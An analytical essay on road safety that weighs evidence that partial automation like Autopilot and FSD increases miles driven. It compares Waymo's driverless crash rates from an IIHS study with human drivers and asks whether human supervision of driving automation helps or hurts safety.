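A system that reduces crashes per mile can prevent fewer crashes than expected if it leads people to drive more. Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021), in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, surveyed 940 users of partial automation in electric cars in California. Among the 628 with Autopilot, 36% said it led them to make more long trips, and 40% said they drove more in congestion. The policy brief *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled* reports that 21% of those using other makers' systems made more long trips, and suggests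 that automation makes long drives less tiring.

People may misremember how much they used to drive, so Hardman and colleagues also compared the annual mileage of Tesla owners with and without Autopilot. They used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each owner is to have Autopilot from characteristics such as age, income and commute, then compares owners with similar likelihoods. They estimated that Autopilot adds 4,884 miles a year (95% confidence interval 411 to 9,357). The estimate for only the owners who had Autopilot was similar, at 4,680 miles, but was not statistically significant.

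The true effect could be much smaller. Axios' *How partially automated vehicles could lead to more driving* (2018) raises the possibility that people who already drive a lot are more likely to buy a Tesla or become comfortable with Autopilot. The matching adjusted for commuting distance, but not for plans to take more road trips. Autopilot owners also remained somewhat more likely to have free charging, which is another reason to drive more. Some of the extra miles may have replaced trips in a household's other car.

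*Adoption of partially automated vehicle technology features* (Asmussen, Mondal and Bhat, 2022) is less relevant than its title implies, because it includes backup cameras and blind spot monitoring among those features. The study used a survey of about 1,000 people in Austin, Texas. According to McCahill (2022) in *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (vehicle miles traveled), it estimated that backup cameras and adaptive cruise control together add about 1,200 miles of driving a year, and that these features plus automatic braking add about 2,300. Automatic braking seems unlikely to make people drive so much more, so differences between owners of cars with and without these features may explain part of the result.

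Even if the estimate of 4,884 extra miles is right, crashes during the extra driving would probably cancel only part of a large benefit. At the manual rate for all roads, 1,000 people who each drive 12,000 miles a year would have about 6.1 airbag crashes a year. If they used FSD for half their driving and it halved their crash rate on those miles, they would avoid 1.5 of these crashes. Driving another 4,884 miles each at FSD's highway rate would add 0.6 crashes, or about 40% of the number avoided.

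Those extra miles could be riskier than average if people set off tired because they expect the car to help. If the added trips are 2.6 times as risky as ordinary highway driving with FSD, the whole benefit disappears. But a tired person who would have driven anyway may be safer with FSD on. A crash rate per mile doesn't show which trips people would otherwise have skipped.

### Driverless cars as a contrast

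Waymo's taxis operate with nobody in the driver's seat, although remote staff can assist them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, found that these taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

Much of the work was making the two crash rates comparable, because the federal order then in force required companies to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024, which left 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. They then read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and famous company names. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Of that 22%,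 64 crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

For comparison, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. They excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

The result doesn't depend on Waymo driving mostly in safer cities. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes instead of 64, which gives almost the same ratio (64 / 192 = 0.33). The advantage varied from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes.

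The match is still imperfect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers', so the two groups probably drove on different kinds of streets. It is also subjective to judge from a written account whether someone would have called the police. The 81% reduction in injury crashes is partly due to empty taxis, since about half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt.

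The study is good evidence that low crash rates are possible without a supervising driver. It doesn't show that supervision makes cars more dangerous, or that FSD would be safe without it. Waymo uses a different system and operates only in limited areas, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD would crash if no one stepped in. Waymo's 68% reduction also can't be compared directly with FSD's reduction of about half, because Waymo's is measured against all vehicles and includes milder crashes, whereas FSD's is measured against Teslas with crash avoidance features and includes only crashes in which an airbag deployed.

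A better test would compare the same Waymo cars with and without a supervisor. The other 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened during supervised use, but Waymo publishes only mileage for driverless use, so the researchers could not calculate a supervised crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that partial automation involves different risks.

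### Is supervision a safeguard or the weak part?

Tesla argues that FSD doesn't need to be flawless, because the car monitors the road constantly while the driver corrects its mistakes. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* defends the testing of prototypes on similar grounds. It says nobody expects the car or its safety driver to be perfect, and compares the pair to a teenager learning to drive beside an adult. But a learner's frequent mistakes keep the adult alert, while someone whose car has driven well for months has much less reason to expect a mistake.

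MITRE warns that systems relying on a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key is making sure the supervisor can intervene effectively, which is "easier said than done."

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Adding a supervisor to a given machine can increase crashes only if the supervisor's actions cause more crashes than they prevent. A supervisor can cause an individual crash, as in the fatal Texas crash where the driver overrode the system, but is unlikely to cause more than they prevent overall if the machine still makes frequent errors. The stronger criticism is that supervision lets a carmaker sell a machine that isn't ready to drive alone. The machine and supervisor together then have to be safer than manual driving, and they could be less safe even if the supervisor prevents most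 of the machine's crashes.

Researchers who spoke to Reuters correctly objected that Tesla is comparing one human driver with another who is using FSD, but this doesn't undermine the claim that people crash less when they use FSD.

Whether the combination of driver and machine works depends heavily on when drivers stop paying attention. If they look away only when the machine is very unlikely to make an error, they could be inattentive a fifth of the time and still catch nearly all of its errors. But the road can look easy just before the machine fails, as it probably did to the Ford driver in San Antonio.
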